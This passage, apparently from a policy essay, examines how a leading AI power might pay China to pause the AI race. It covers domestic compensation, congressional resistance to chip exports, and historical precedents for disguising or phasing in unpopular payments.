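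The same reasoning applies to a leader that pays its rival. In the even fight over a prize worth 100, a payment of 40 leaves the leader with 60, compared with 30 from fighting. Suppose the leader's AI companies have to fund the payment and end up 20 worse off than without a deal, while the rest of the public ends up 50 better off. The government could take 20 from the public and give it to the companies. If only half of the money reached the companies, the government would have to take 40, and the deal would still benefit both groups. If less than 40 per cent reached them, it would have to take more than 50, and no transfer could satisfy both groups.

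Political opposition would probably be the largest source of friction. Few voters would want to subsidise some of the world's richest companies to make up for money sent to China. But governments can move large sums when the public thinks the reason is fair. Davis points to research by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who found that countries heavily involved in the First World War sharply raised taxes on high incomes, with labour groups arguing that the rich should share the burden. An American president might defend a tax on AI profits similarly if voters believed that the deal had prevented a war.

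### Congress and sales to China

Members of Congress already object to China buying American chips at full price. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a bill requiring advanced chips to carry location tracking, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of handing China the technology to win the AI race. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months to the annual defence bill. Congress would presumably resist gifts even more than it resists sales that earn American companies money.

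The companies' position depends on who pays. Roll Call reports that industry groups representing Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and others lobbied hard against the export bills, though Anthropic did not join them. Many of the same companies would presumably fight a tax on their profits for China's benefit. Davis's model suggests that their influence could help or block a deal, depending on whether it brings them sales or requires them to pay.

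Some members of Congress support an AI agreement with China. In September 2026, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate common standards for advanced AI with Xi, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, as IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported. Such a deal would hold both countries to the same limits, so it would be much easier to defend in an election than a payment to China. Pollsters have apparently not asked Americans whether they would pay China to stop racing.

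The Chinese government would also have to compensate domestic groups that lose from a deal, even though it does not need to win a Senate vote. AI companies, their investors and parts of the armed forces would give up a great deal, while the payment might go to the treasury rather than to them. The government can overrule these groups more easily than an American president could overrule their counterparts. It would have more trouble explaining why it agreed to second place to a public that it has taught to expect the end of a century of national humiliation.

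### Making a payment easier to accept

Governments have often made awkward payments more acceptable by changing their form, for example by paying in goods bought from people who might otherwise object. From 1954 Washington bought American farmers' surplus crops and sent them abroad as food aid, which gave farm states a reason to support the aid. It could similarly give China AI services or medicines bought from American companies.

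A president can also provide some benefits, such as export licences, without asking Congress for money, but these can provoke criticism at home before the rival gains anything from them. The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. When a House committee published the figures in November, a former official called it astonishing that more than 30 per cent were for companies the Pentagon links to China's military. Few of the chips are known to have arrived, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping its H200s to China.

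An international fund can make a payment look less like tribute. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries to replace harmful chemicals. China joined the treaty the following year and became the fund's largest recipient, with the United States among its main contributors. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so recipients share control of the money, which makes it look less like charity. The sums were modest, though, and every country benefited directly from a healthier ozone layer.

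Two governments can also describe the same money differently. When Japan and South Korea established relations in 1965, Japan provided 300 million dollars in grants and 200 million in loans. Japan called this economic cooperation, while the South Korean government told its public that the money settled claims from Japan's colonial rule. The negotiations had already provoked protests so large that South Korea declared martial law in 1964. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ruled that the settlement did not cover forced labourers' claims for damages, which revived the dispute.

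Complete secrecy protects the payer best. President Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by promising in private to remove American missiles from Turkey, and he kept the promise. But Khrushchev could not tell the world what he had won, and many people saw the outcome as a Soviet defeat. A secret payment does little for a rival that wants recognition. The payer can also back out more easily, because it risks less of its reputation on a promise that nobody else has heard.

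Leaders can sometimes win approval for an unpopular concession that they make openly, especially if it takes effect slowly. In 1977 President Carter signed treaties to hand the Panama Canal to Panama, although polls mostly showed more Americans against the idea than for it. Ronald Reagan, who opposed giving up the canal, said "We bought it, we paid for it, it's ours". The Senate approved both treaties in 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than the required two-thirds. The handover was not complete until the last day of 1999, so Americans had time to get used to it, but Panama had a long wait. In his inaugural address in January 2025, President Trump said that the United States was taking the canal back.
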